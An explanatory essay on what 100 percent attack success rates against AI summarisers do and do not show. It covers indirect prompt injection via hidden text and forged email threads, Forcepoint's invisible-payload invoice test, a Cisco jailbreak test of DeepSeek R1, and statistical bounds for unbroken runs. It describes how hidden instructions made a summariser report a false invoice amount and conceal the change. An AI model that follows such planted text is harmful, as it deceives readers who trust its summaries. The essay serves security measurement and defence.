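# What a 100 percent success rate in manipulating AI summaries does and does not establish

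## What does a success rate for manipulating AI summaries measure?

An AI summariser is a language model, with the software around it, that condenses a document, email, web page or meeting for a reader. People use one to avoid going through the source, so they can't easily tell when the summary departs from it. Anyone who can write into the source, such as a supplier, a job applicant or a criminal, can exploit this by adding text meant to change the summary. Security researchers imitate these attacks by adding such text (the payload), running the summariser, and counting how often the summary comes out changed. This gives the success rate, which papers often call the attack success rate (ASR). Some researchers report a rate of 100 percent from a handful of test cases or even a single one.

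### Instructions and ordinary-looking content

The best-known method is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of treating them as content. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material to summarise as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The method is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the AI system. The mail program or browser delivers the instructions along with the email or page. Attackers often hide the instructions from people, for instance in invisible text, so that the model reads something the person cannot see.

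Attempts to manipulate AI systems also occur outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on about 11,700 pages. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The security firm Barracuda has analysed phishing emails that contain a lure for the recipient and a hidden instruction for the AI that summarises the inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Ordinary companies do something similar. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, intended to make the assistant remember a lasting preference for the company, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization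 Features* (2026).

A manipulator can also influence a summary without giving the model instructions, using only words that everyone in the room hears. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) describe a milder practice that they call AI summarization optimization, by analogy with search-engine optimisation. A participant who knows that an AI notetaker is listening can phrase a point the way a summary would, echo the headings the tool uses in its output, raise the point early or at a change of topic, and repeat it. Evron and Schneier expect this to work because summarisation models give extra weight to sentences that look like summary sentences, and more weight to the beginning and end of a transcript than to the middle. The essay relies on earlier research into how models weigh text, and reports no test or success rate.

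A success rate for this second practice would be hard to define, because emphasis is a matter of degree and the speaker may have had every right to make the point. It is also unclear whether, in an honest version of the meeting, the speaker would never have raised the matter or would have raised it once, flatly, in the middle. A planted instruction, by contrast, is either in the source or not, and it is usually meant to produce a particular false statement that a researcher can look for. Published figures of 100 percent are easier to interpret when they concern such a statement, as in the next example.

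### Forcepoint's email test

In August 2026 X-Labs, the research group of the security company Forcepoint, published a small test of an email summariser. Forcepoint's products include email filtering, so it has a commercial interest in readers finding the threat serious. That is a reason to read the report's wording closely, though not to doubt its counts. The title of Gibney's report, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, is accurate. Without the word "Run", it would falsely claim that the payload hijacked every email summariser, when X-Labs tested only one.

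Gibney built the summariser in an isolated laboratory set-up with synthetic data. An add-in for the mail program Outlook passed the message's headers and body to a script. The script joined them into a single prompt and sent it to claude-haiku-4-5, a small Anthropic model, with a bare two-sentence instruction to summarise the email. The add-in then displayed the answer. Gibney deliberately left out the usual protections, and attributes the weakness to merging the headers with the body and to the bare instruction. The test was not an attack on Outlook, any named product or the model itself.

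Gibney tested two versions of a business email about a meeting and an unpaid invoice. They looked almost identical on screen, except for a little extra white space in one. The recipient saw 537 characters of the altered version, but the model received 1,009, because 472 characters of the payload were invisible. The payload contained a different date, an invoice amount more than five times the real one, a claim that the visible message was out of date, and an instruction not to mention the substitution in the summary. Gibney chose four outcomes before starting, then ran each version through the summariser ten times.

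| Outcome fixed in advance | Clean email | Email with payload |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives the false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Summary gives the false date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Summary names the person in the real message | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Summary gives the real deadline, 21 August | 10/10 | 0/10 |

No summary of the altered email mixed true and false details in a way that might have made a reader suspicious, and none mentioned that a second version existed.

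Gibney acknowledges the limits of the test, which used one message, one model and ten runs of each version. The payload was both invisible and an instruction, so the result could not show what either feature would do alone. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, was set to 0. That makes repeated runs nearly identical and leaves higher settings untested. The pipeline also had no guardrails, which Gibney describes as the most vulnerable way to build such a system.

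In a follow-up of 28 September 2026, X-Labs tested the payload's two features, hidden text and an explicit instruction to the AI, separately. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers forged what looked like another message in the same email thread. They showed it in plain view, pushed it below thirty blank lines, or hid it, each with and without the instruction, which made six test emails. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) reports that they ran each email ten times and that the false amount, EUR 46,200, appeared in all 60 summaries. The genuine invoice was for EUR 8,650. The 60 include the ten summaries of the email in which the forgery was in plain view and no sentence addressed the AI.

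So the attack worked on this summariser without concealment or a command. The forged headers were apparently enough to make the false message look like the newer one. But a person reading the plain-view email might have drawn the same conclusion, so the summary could fairly be called a faithful account of a fraudulent email. The count of 60 out of 60 doesn't show whether that description fits better than calling the summariser manipulated.

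### One hundred percent of what?

A scenario is a combination of a source document, a manipulation goal and a task for the summariser. The August test had one scenario, in which the task was to summarise the invoice email and the goal was to replace its facts. A run is one execution of a scenario on one system, and Gibney carried out ten with the payload. The payload is the added text, which is not part of the scenario, so a researcher can try several payloads in the same scenario, as the follow-up more or less did.

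A success rate also depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a summary counts as manipulated. Gibney's judge was a rule that counted a summary as manipulated if it contained the false amount, and few people would dispute its verdicts. Looser goals leave more room for interpretation, and the choice of what counts as success can change the result greatly. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of AI summaries of security logs, scored one set of attacks at 0.00 when success meant an explicit false label and at 0.96 when it also covered omitting or softening the evidence of an intrusion.

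The ten control runs used the same source and conditions but no payload. The control matters little for the false amount, since a summariser is very unlikely to invent EUR 46,200 by itself. It matters much more for the omissions. Summaries leave things out, so a missing deadline is evidence of manipulation only if the summariser normally includes it, as it did in all ten control runs. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long inputs, includes the same check by measuring how often a model meets the attacker's goal without an attack. On an email-summary task, deepseek-llm-7b-chat did so at a rate of 0.02, compared with 0.34 to 0.79 under six kinds of attack. If the rate without an attack had been 0.30, the weaker attacks would have had almost no effect.

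Gibney's "every run" refers to one payload that succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, in one scenario and on one model. The success rate is 100 percent whether it is counted by runs, scenarios, models or payloads, so a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which count it refers to. The follow-up raises the totals to 60 of 60 runs and 6 of 6 email variants, but all six variants carry the same false amount through the same kind of unguarded test pipeline.

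Larger studies show that a success rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that turn industrial documents into paperwork such as customs classifications and inspection records. Of 3,000 runs with a payload, 1,953 succeeded, or 65.1 percent. Another 150 runs without a payload served as a baseline. The 65.1 percent pools different models, documents, payloads and ways of inserting them. Payloads meant to falsify content succeeded in 97 percent of runs on predictive maintenance, while those meant to override the task succeeded in 36 percent of runs on customs classification. A study limited to the first combination would have reported a rate close to Gibney's, even though the attack usually failed in the second.

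A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through this for jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to comply with requests that it ought to refuse. Despite its name, they point out, an attack success rate usually counts attack *goals*, and researchers differ over when a goal counts as achieved. One earlier study reported 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. For its own method it had generated 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising, while the rival got a single response. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

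1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *K* = 392 independent attempts is 0.98. If one success is enough to count, a method that fails 99 times in 100 would therefore seem to work almost every time.

The same thing can happen with summaries. Suppose a payload works in one run out of ten, and a researcher tests five scenarios with fifty independent runs each, counting a scenario as a success if any run succeeds. Each scenario then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995, and all five succeed about 97 times in 100. The researcher can then truthfully report a 100 percent success rate across scenarios, even though the payload fails in nine runs out of ten. Gibney's test avoids this problem because it required all ten runs to succeed, and they did. Not every report states its rule this clearly. Chouldechova and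 colleagues found that jailbreaking studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the computation out of the published code.

### What happened, what would happen, and how bad it is

Even if the counting is clear and the judge is sound, there is still the question of what can be concluded from a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues answer it with a distinction from medical statistics. In their example, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. This is a descriptive claim about only the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would help patients in general is inferential, and requires a defined population and some reason to think that the trial patients represent it. The claim that the treatment is *better* is evaluative. It also requires a judgement that three-year survival is the right thing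 to care about, whatever the side effects or the price.

The corresponding population for a manipulation test is the target population: the full range of scenarios to which a claim is meant to apply, of which the tested ones are a part. In notation adapted from theirs, let *X* be a scenario drawn from the target population *D*, let *L*(*X*) be the summary that the system produces, and let *s* be the true criterion of manipulation, equal to 1 when the summary meets it. The quantity of interest is

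α = P[*s*(*L*(*X*)) = 1], with *X* drawn from *D*.

Researchers observe their judge's average verdict over the scenarios they tested, not α itself. That average can differ from α because the sample is small, because the judge departs from *s*, or because the scenarios did not come from *D*. The last problem applies fully to Gibney's email, which he wrote for the purpose, and more runs of the same email would not fix it.

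What a result of 10 out of 10 shows therefore depends on the choice of *D*. If *D* is this one email in this one pipeline at temperature 0, the test is very good evidence that another run would give the same result. If *D* is all business email passing through unguarded summarisers, the test includes only one example, which its author chose. If *D* is email passing through commercial products, the test may not include any examples, because a product may well have the protections that Gibney left out.

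Published statements about the test differ in which of these populations they describe. The blog post says that Gibney would expect similar results from other models in an unguarded pipeline. This expectation is plausible, but the post gives no data to support it. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, later paraphrased Gibney as saying that the measurement proves the attack reliable in production conditions. He may have put it more carefully. As reported, the claim contradicts his own caveats that the test ran on synthetic data, in a laboratory, on a system made as weak as possible.

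Evaluative claims, such as how unsafe email summarisers are, also require a judgement about which manipulations matter. A false invoice amount and a wrong meeting time both score 10/10 in Gibney's table, but the first could cost a company money, while the second will mostly cause annoyance. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point with a deliberately silly criterion that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". One could measure that rate with perfect accuracy and learn nothing about safety. Their paper is mainly about comparing success rates, but readers are likely to compare even a lone 100 percent with other rates, because it looks worse than all of them. The fact that 100 exceeds 65.1 doesn't show that Gibney's summariser is less safe than the systems in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, because the first figure comes from a single payload on a single email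 and the second from a deliberate mixture.

They allow that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, may serve only as an "existence proof", an example that shows a failure is possible without measuring how common it is. Gibney's result is strong as an existence proof. It shows that in at least one working pipeline, invisible text can replace the figures in a summary without leaving the reader any sign of it. A single successful run alongside a clean one would have shown the same thing, as would a success rate of 10 percent.

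Indirect prompt injection was also already known by 2026. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the generative AI project at the software-security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated it in 2024 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant, using emails and documents the attacker controlled. Wilson still thought Gibney's test was a good educational demonstration because it was simple and others could reproduce it.

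## How much can a short run of successes prove?

Ten successes out of ten could come from an attack that always works, or from one that fails one time in ten and happened not to fail during the test. A researcher can calculate how far below 100 percent the true rate could be if they drew each scenario independently from the target population and judged every summary without error. Few tests meet both conditions (Gibney's ran a single email ten times), so the calculation gives roughly the most that a short run of successes can prove.

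As before, let α be the true success rate across the target population. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is α^*n*. An attack with a true rate of 90 percent would score ten out of ten in 35 percent of ten-trial tests. At a true rate of 80 percent, that falls to 11 percent of tests, and at 50 percent to about one test in a thousand. A reader who sees ten out of ten can largely rule out a true rate of 50 percent, but has little reason to prefer 100 percent to 95, since an attack that works 95 percent of the time would get the same score in 60 percent of tests.

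### The interval of zero width

Researchers usually express this kind of uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. That is a range produced by a method which, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true value 95 percent of the time. The textbook method takes the observed success rate *r* and gives

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much *r* would vary from one test to the next. The method, called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 6 successes out of 10, it gives a wide but sensible range of about 30 to 90 percent. For 10 out of 10, the term 1 − *r* is zero, so the range runs from 100 percent to 100 percent.

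Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. The formula uses the variation in the observed results to estimate how much results could vary, and ten identical results have no variation. It gives the same answer for 1 out of 1 as for 1,000 out of 1,000. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that draws new samples from the observed results, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from ten successes consists of ten successes. Bowyer and colleagues plotted published results from a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions and a set of 15 competition mathematics problems, and found zero-width error bars in both.

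They ran a simulation to see how badly the textbook interval does in general. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 sets. Since they knew the true rates, they could count how often each type of interval contained the true rate, which is called its coverage. The textbook and bootstrap intervals both had lower coverage than their labels claimed. Even with 100 results, the textbook interval labelled 95 percent had a coverage of only 92.5 percent.

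Unbroken runs explain a good part of the shortfall. If every true rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then every count of successes from 0 to *n* is also equally likely. Two of those *n* + 1 counts (none and all) produce an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate unless that rate is exactly 0 or 1. On average, zero-width intervals occur in half of all tests with three results and in 18 percent of tests with ten. With three results, the "95 percent" interval therefore contains the true rate at most about half the time.

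The textbook interval is less reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, as it presumably is for an attack that never failed in testing. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated twelve true rates between 2 and 98 percent, most of them far from 50 percent. The textbook interval contained the true rate 69 percent of the time with 15 results, 80 percent with 30 and 91 percent with 100.

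Textbooks warn about this. A common rule allows the formula only if the expected or observed numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 (or 10). An unbroken run contains no failures, so the version based on observed counts would rule out the formula even after a million successes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that such rules don't make the formula reliable. In one of their examples, the true rate is 0.5 percent, which by symmetry is equivalent to 99.5 percent. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592.

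### An exact lower bound

A better approach is to ask which true rates would make the observed run too much of a coincidence. With a threshold of 5 percent, the answer is every rate for which α^*n* is less than 0.05, that is, every rate below

0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound. It is "exact" because it uses the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of a bell curve, and "one-sided" because it only limits how low the rate could be. Whatever the true rate is, this method sets the bound too high in at most 5 percent of tests. For ten successes, the bound is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 0.74.

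| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the true rate | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 50 | 94% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.003% |

For ten successes in ten trials, 74 percent is a lower bound on the attack's success rate, not an estimate of it, and higher rates explain the result better. But if a report gives only "100 percent", the reader can't tell whether the test allows for one failure in four or one in thirty.

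The 95 percent level is a convention. A stricter reader can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which lowers the bound for ten successes to 63 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small clinical trials in which no patient suffers an adverse event, recommends a formula with an adjustable level for the same reason.

### Why other methods give other numbers

Statistical software will often print something other than 74 percent for ten out of ten. The commonest alternatives are below, rounded to whole percentages.

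| Method | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, lower end | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exact, one-sided | 37 | 74 | 94 |
| Exact, two-sided (Clopper–Pearson), lower end | 29 | 69 | 93 |
| Wilson, two-sided, lower end | 44 | 72 | 93 |
| Rule of three | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| Bayesian with uniform prior, 5 percent point | 47 | 76 | 94 |
| Bayesian with uniform prior, mean (an estimate, not a bound) | 80 | 92 | 98 |

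The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same reasoning as the exact bound but allows for error in both directions, with 2.5 percent at each end. After an unbroken run of successes, its upper end is always 100 percent, so the allowance there is unused, and its lower end is 0.025^(1/*n*). This is why it gives a lower limit of 69 percent where the one-sided bound gives 74. The one-sided figure is the better choice for a reader who only wants to know how low the true rate might be.

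Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut called the rule of three to surgeons. If *n* operations have produced no complications, surgeons should assume that the risk could be as high as 3/*n*. Likewise, an attack that has succeeded in all *n* trials could have a true success rate as low as 1 − 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the rule relies on an approximation that works only when 3/*n* is small. Eypasch and colleagues limit it to more than 30 cases. The rule is a little too pessimistic at ten trials and useless at three, where it allows a success rate of zero even though the attack has succeeded.

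The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps the bell curve but repairs the standard error. Instead of calculating it from the observed rate, Wilson's method calculates it from each candidate value of α and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 standard errors of what the researcher saw. When *r* = 1, the lowest such value satisfies

(1 − α)² = 1.96² × α(1 − α)/*n*,

which simplifies to α = *n*/(*n* + 3.84). For ten successes this is 10/13.84, or 72 percent.

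Many statisticians prefer Wilson's interval to Clopper–Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's (or a Bayesian interval) because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. Successes come in whole numbers, so a method that guarantees at least 95 percent coverage for every possible true rate has to exceed 95 percent for most of them. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper–Pearson averaged about 98 percent coverage and Wilson about 95 percent, and Arawjo also recommends Wilson. Two papers on testing AI agents, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), use or propose Wilson's interval because the textbook interval shrinks to zero width when the observed success rate is 0 or 100 percent.

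The case for the Wilson interval is weaker for a very short unbroken run. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports near-nominal coverage even at three runs and extreme rates. That is fair on average, but not for every true rate. Wilson's lower end for three successes out of three is 44 percent, but an attack with a true rate just below that would succeed three times in a row in about 8 percent of tests. A two-sided 95 percent interval is supposed to miss the true rate at each end in no more than 2.5 percent of tests. Brown and colleagues, who also recommend Wilson for small samples, note that its coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. For a lower bound on an attack that never failed, the exact formula is simpler and keeps the error rate within 2.5 percent.

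A Bayesian calculation assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true rate α, whereas the exact bound only shows which values would make the result surprising. The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution describing what one believed about α before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is uniform, so that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, ten successes lead to a Beta(11, 1) distribution, in which the probability that α lies below *x* is *x*^11. The mean is 11/12, or 92 percent. There is a 5 percent probability that the true rate is below 76 percent and a 69 percent probability that it is above 90 percent. The 76 percent figure is close to the exact bound of 74 percent because, with a uniform prior, ten successes give the same bound that the exact method gives for eleven.

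The mean of 92 percent looks much more favourable to the attack than the other figures only because it describes the middle of the range. It also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a researcher has seen many payloads fail and thinks this one probably works about 10 percent of the time, which is a prior of Beta(1, 9). Ten successes raise the mean to 55 percent. A hundred raise it only to 92 percent, compared with 99 percent for the researcher who began with the uniform prior.

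Statisticians disagree about whether to use such beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using them, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results when an event has never occurred. For ten successes in ten attempts, for example, Jeffreys's prior, another standard neutral choice, puts the mean at 95 percent and the 5 percent point at 83 percent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because subjective priors are hard to justify and can introduce bias. They also tested what happens when the uniform prior is wrong, for example when true rates cluster around 83 percent. The intervals were too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and improved fairly quickly with more data. The uniform prior seems the better default for a published security test, since the company that runs the test may have an interest in the result. Readers who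 know about similar attacks can still apply that knowledge afterwards.

### How long a run would be enough?

The exact bound also tells a researcher how many successes to aim for. To support the claim that the true rate is above some value *c*, an unbroken run must have at least

ln 0.05 / ln *c*

successes, rounded up. Five are enough for "more than half the time". A claim of more than 90 percent takes 29, more than 95 percent takes 59, and more than 99 percent takes 299. For 99.9 percent the number is 2,995. No finite run can establish that an attack always works, because a sufficiently rare failure could always have stayed out of the sample.

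These numbers assume that no trial fails. If one does, a researcher needs 46 trials in total instead of 29 to claim a success rate above 90 percent, and has to fix that number in advance rather than continue until the results look right. An attack with a true success rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, so a researcher who wants to show that it beats 90 percent should plan a larger test and expect some failures.

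Much smaller samples are enough to refute the claim that an attack almost never works. For a single success in a single trial, the exact lower bound on the success rate is 5 percent, which counts against a defender who says the attack works one time in a thousand. If the true rate were 10 percent, three successes in a row would happen one time in a thousand, and ten in a row one time in ten billion. This reasoning holds only if the researcher reports every payload tried. Someone who tests a thousand payloads three times each, when each works 10 percent of the time, can expect one to succeed all three times and could publish that one alone.

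### Fifty out of fifty

A well-known 100 percent result, for jailbreaking rather than summaries, comes closer than most to the conditions behind these formulas. On 31 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1, then a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cisco drew 50 prompts uniformly at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50.

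The exact lower bound for 50 out of 50 is 94 percent. It rises slightly because the 50 prompts came from a list of only 400. If the algorithm had been unable to break R1 on 22 or more of the 400 behaviours, a random 50 would have missed all of them less than 5 percent of the time. So the algorithm could probably have broken R1 on at least 379 of the 400, or 95 percent. That is a strong result, but only for HarmBench and this algorithm. Cisco counted a behaviour as a success if the algorithm found any jailbreak for it, and the post doesn't give the number of attempts, so a single attempt may succeed much less often.

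Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised the model's safety mechanisms. The comparison with other models gives this little support. Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 had a 96 percent attack success rate in the same test, or 48 out of 50. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the two failed attacks were divided between them by chance, both failures would be Llama's one time in four. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference from OpenAI's o1, which Cisco found blocked most of the attacks. If the algorithm could break a model only half the time, it would succeed on all 50 prompts about once in a quadrillion tests.

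## Do repeated runs count as separate evidence?

Cisco's 50 trials used 50 different prompts, whereas all ten of Gibney's used the same email and the same summariser. Repeating a scenario shows whether an attack works reliably on that scenario, but a researcher has to test different scenarios to learn whether it works across them. Both kinds of trial count equally towards the percentage, so five scenarios run ten times each can appear in a report as "50 out of 50", the same score as Cisco's.

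### Temperature and near-copies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(score/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 88 percent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 98 percent of the time. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is known as greedy decoding. The same input should then always give the same output.

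At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer to the same request every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025, tested whether four small open models refused 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent. Larsen suggests that rounding is the likely cause. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can change with the workload, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently.

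Gibney ran each email through the summariser ten times to see how much the output varied and to confirm that the injection worked consistently. The runs show that it did for this message at temperature 0, but that setting removes most of the variation that repeats are meant to reveal. If the summariser was fully deterministic, the last nine runs repeated the first and added no evidence.

Greedy decoding can also give an attack a perfect record even if it has only a narrow advantage. Suppose the summary depends on a single token, and the token that produces the false amount has a 51 percent chance at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the software picks that token every time. The attack would succeed in ten out of ten laboratory runs at temperature 0, but only about half the time in a product that runs at temperature 1. Gibney's counts don't show whether his payload made the false amount slightly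 or much more likely than the alternatives.

### Two sources of variation

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the attack succeeds on a single run of scenario *i*. The average of *p*ᵢ across the target population is α, the true success rate. If a researcher draws *m* scenarios at random and runs each one *k* times, the variance of the observed success rate (the square of its standard error) is

Var(*p*ᵢ)/*m* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*mk*).

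Var(*p*ᵢ) measures how much the attack's success rate varies between scenarios. It is large if, for example, the attack always works on invoices and never on meeting notes. The formula divides it only by the number of scenarios, so extra runs of the same scenarios don't reduce this term.

The term E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same scenario, averaged over all scenarios. It is zero if every scenario always gives the same result, and largest if every run has a 50 percent chance of success. The formula divides this term by the total number of runs, so adding scenarios or repeats reduces its contribution.

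Two hypothetical attacks, each with a true success rate of 80 percent, show how much the difference matters. Attack A works 80 percent of the time in every scenario, while Attack B always works in 80 percent of scenarios and never works in the rest. A researcher runs each attack ten times in each of five randomly chosen scenarios.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Var(*p*ᵢ) | 0 | 0.16 |
| E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] | 0.16 | 0 |
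| Standard error, 10 runs per scenario | 5.7 points | 17.9 points |
| Standard error, 100 runs per scenario | 1.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Chance of 50 successes out of 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 3 |

Attack B gets a perfect score whenever all five scenarios are of the kind on which it works, which happens a third of the time.

### How many trials are fifty runs worth?

The variance of a single run of a randomly drawn scenario is α(1 − α), which is the sum of Var(*p*ᵢ) and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]. The share that comes from differences between scenarios is

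*r* = Var(*p*ᵢ) / α(1 − α).

Here *r* stands for a correlation, not for an observed success rate. It is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario: 0 for attack A, where one run gives no hint about the next, and 1 for attack B, where one run settles all the others. With *r* in the formula, the variance of the observed rate becomes

α(1 − α) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / (*mk*).

For fully independent runs it would be α(1 − α)/(*mk*). The correlation therefore has the same effect as cutting the number of runs from *mk* to

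*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which is the effective sample size. For five scenarios run ten times each with *r* = 0.9, it is 50/9.1, or about 5.5. The researcher has made 50 runs and has the evidence of five or six independent trials. Even a million runs per scenario would raise the figure only to 5.6.

| Design | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 10 runs | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
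| 5 scenarios, 10 runs each | 50 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 10 scenarios, 5 runs each | 50 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 50 scenarios, 1 run each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Larsen's data on refusals point to a correlation similar to the 0.9 chosen here, which may look pessimistic. If any answer short of a refusal counts as a success for the person asking, the four models' success rate was 17 percent, so the total variance, α(1 − α), is about 0.14. On average, 96.8 percent of a model's 20 answers to a request fell in the same category, which puts the chance variance within a request between 0.016 and 0.034. The correlation is therefore between about 0.75 and 0.9, even though the 20 answers mix four temperatures. Repeats at temperature 0 should be more alike.

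The follow-up test by X-Labs succeeded in all 60 runs, but these also amount to far fewer independent trials. If its six versions of the email counted as six scenarios, a correlation of 0.9 between runs of the same version would make the 60 runs equivalent to 6.6 independent trials. Even that estimate is generous, because the six versions were so alike.

### Why a perfect score hides the correlation

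Researchers normally estimate *r* by comparing how much results vary between scenarios with how much they vary within them. When every run succeeds, both are zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. The results can't distinguish an attack with independent runs and a true success rate of 94 percent from one with perfectly correlated runs and a true rate of 55 percent, because either would succeed in all 50 runs about 5 percent of the time.

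Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouped data, also fail here. They add a term to the ordinary formula for each pair of runs in the same scenario, equal to the product of the two runs' distances from the overall average. If runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, these terms are positive and the standard error grows. With a perfect score, every distance is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the confidence interval again has no width.

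Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, even when some trials fail, both the ordinary and the clustered interval miss the true rate too often in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. This model produces an interval even for a perfect score, but the interval's width then depends heavily on what the researcher assumed about the correlation beforehand.

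A simpler solution is to count each scenario as one trial, however many times the researcher ran it. An attack can't succeed on all ten runs of a scenario more often than it succeeds on the first, so the chance that every run of *m* random scenarios succeeds is at most α^*m*. The exact lower bound for *m* successes in *m* trials is therefore valid however correlated the runs are. For five scenarios the bound is 55 percent, whereas counting all 50 runs as separate trials gives 94 percent. The bound is somewhat too cautious when the correlation is low.

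For Gibney's single email, the bound is only 5 percent, and even that assumes a random draw, whereas he wrote the email himself.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have faced the same problem. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named it in a paper called *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, and the name stuck. E. B. Coleman had made a similar point in 1964. Researchers at the time would test many people on a short list of words, then draw a conclusion about nouns or verbs in general. Their calculations allowed for the possibility that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would produce a different result. In statistical terms, they treated people as a random effect (a sample from a larger population) and words as a fixed effect (the only words of interest). Testing more people made the results more precise for those particular words,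 but it couldn't show that the words were typical, just as more runs can't show that an email is typical.

Clark recommended a test called min *F*′, which combines an analysis across people with an analysis across words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked the methods on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, using either analysis alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Min *F*′ avoided that, but was very conservative when the words differed little from one another. Counting each scenario once is likewise very conservative when the scenarios differ little.

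Even after that warning, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni found the mistake in brain imaging, where researchers show volunteers a set of pictures and generalise to all pictures of that kind. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, they argue for a single model that treats both the volunteers and the pictures as samples. They warn that running a separate analysis for each still yields too many false positives.

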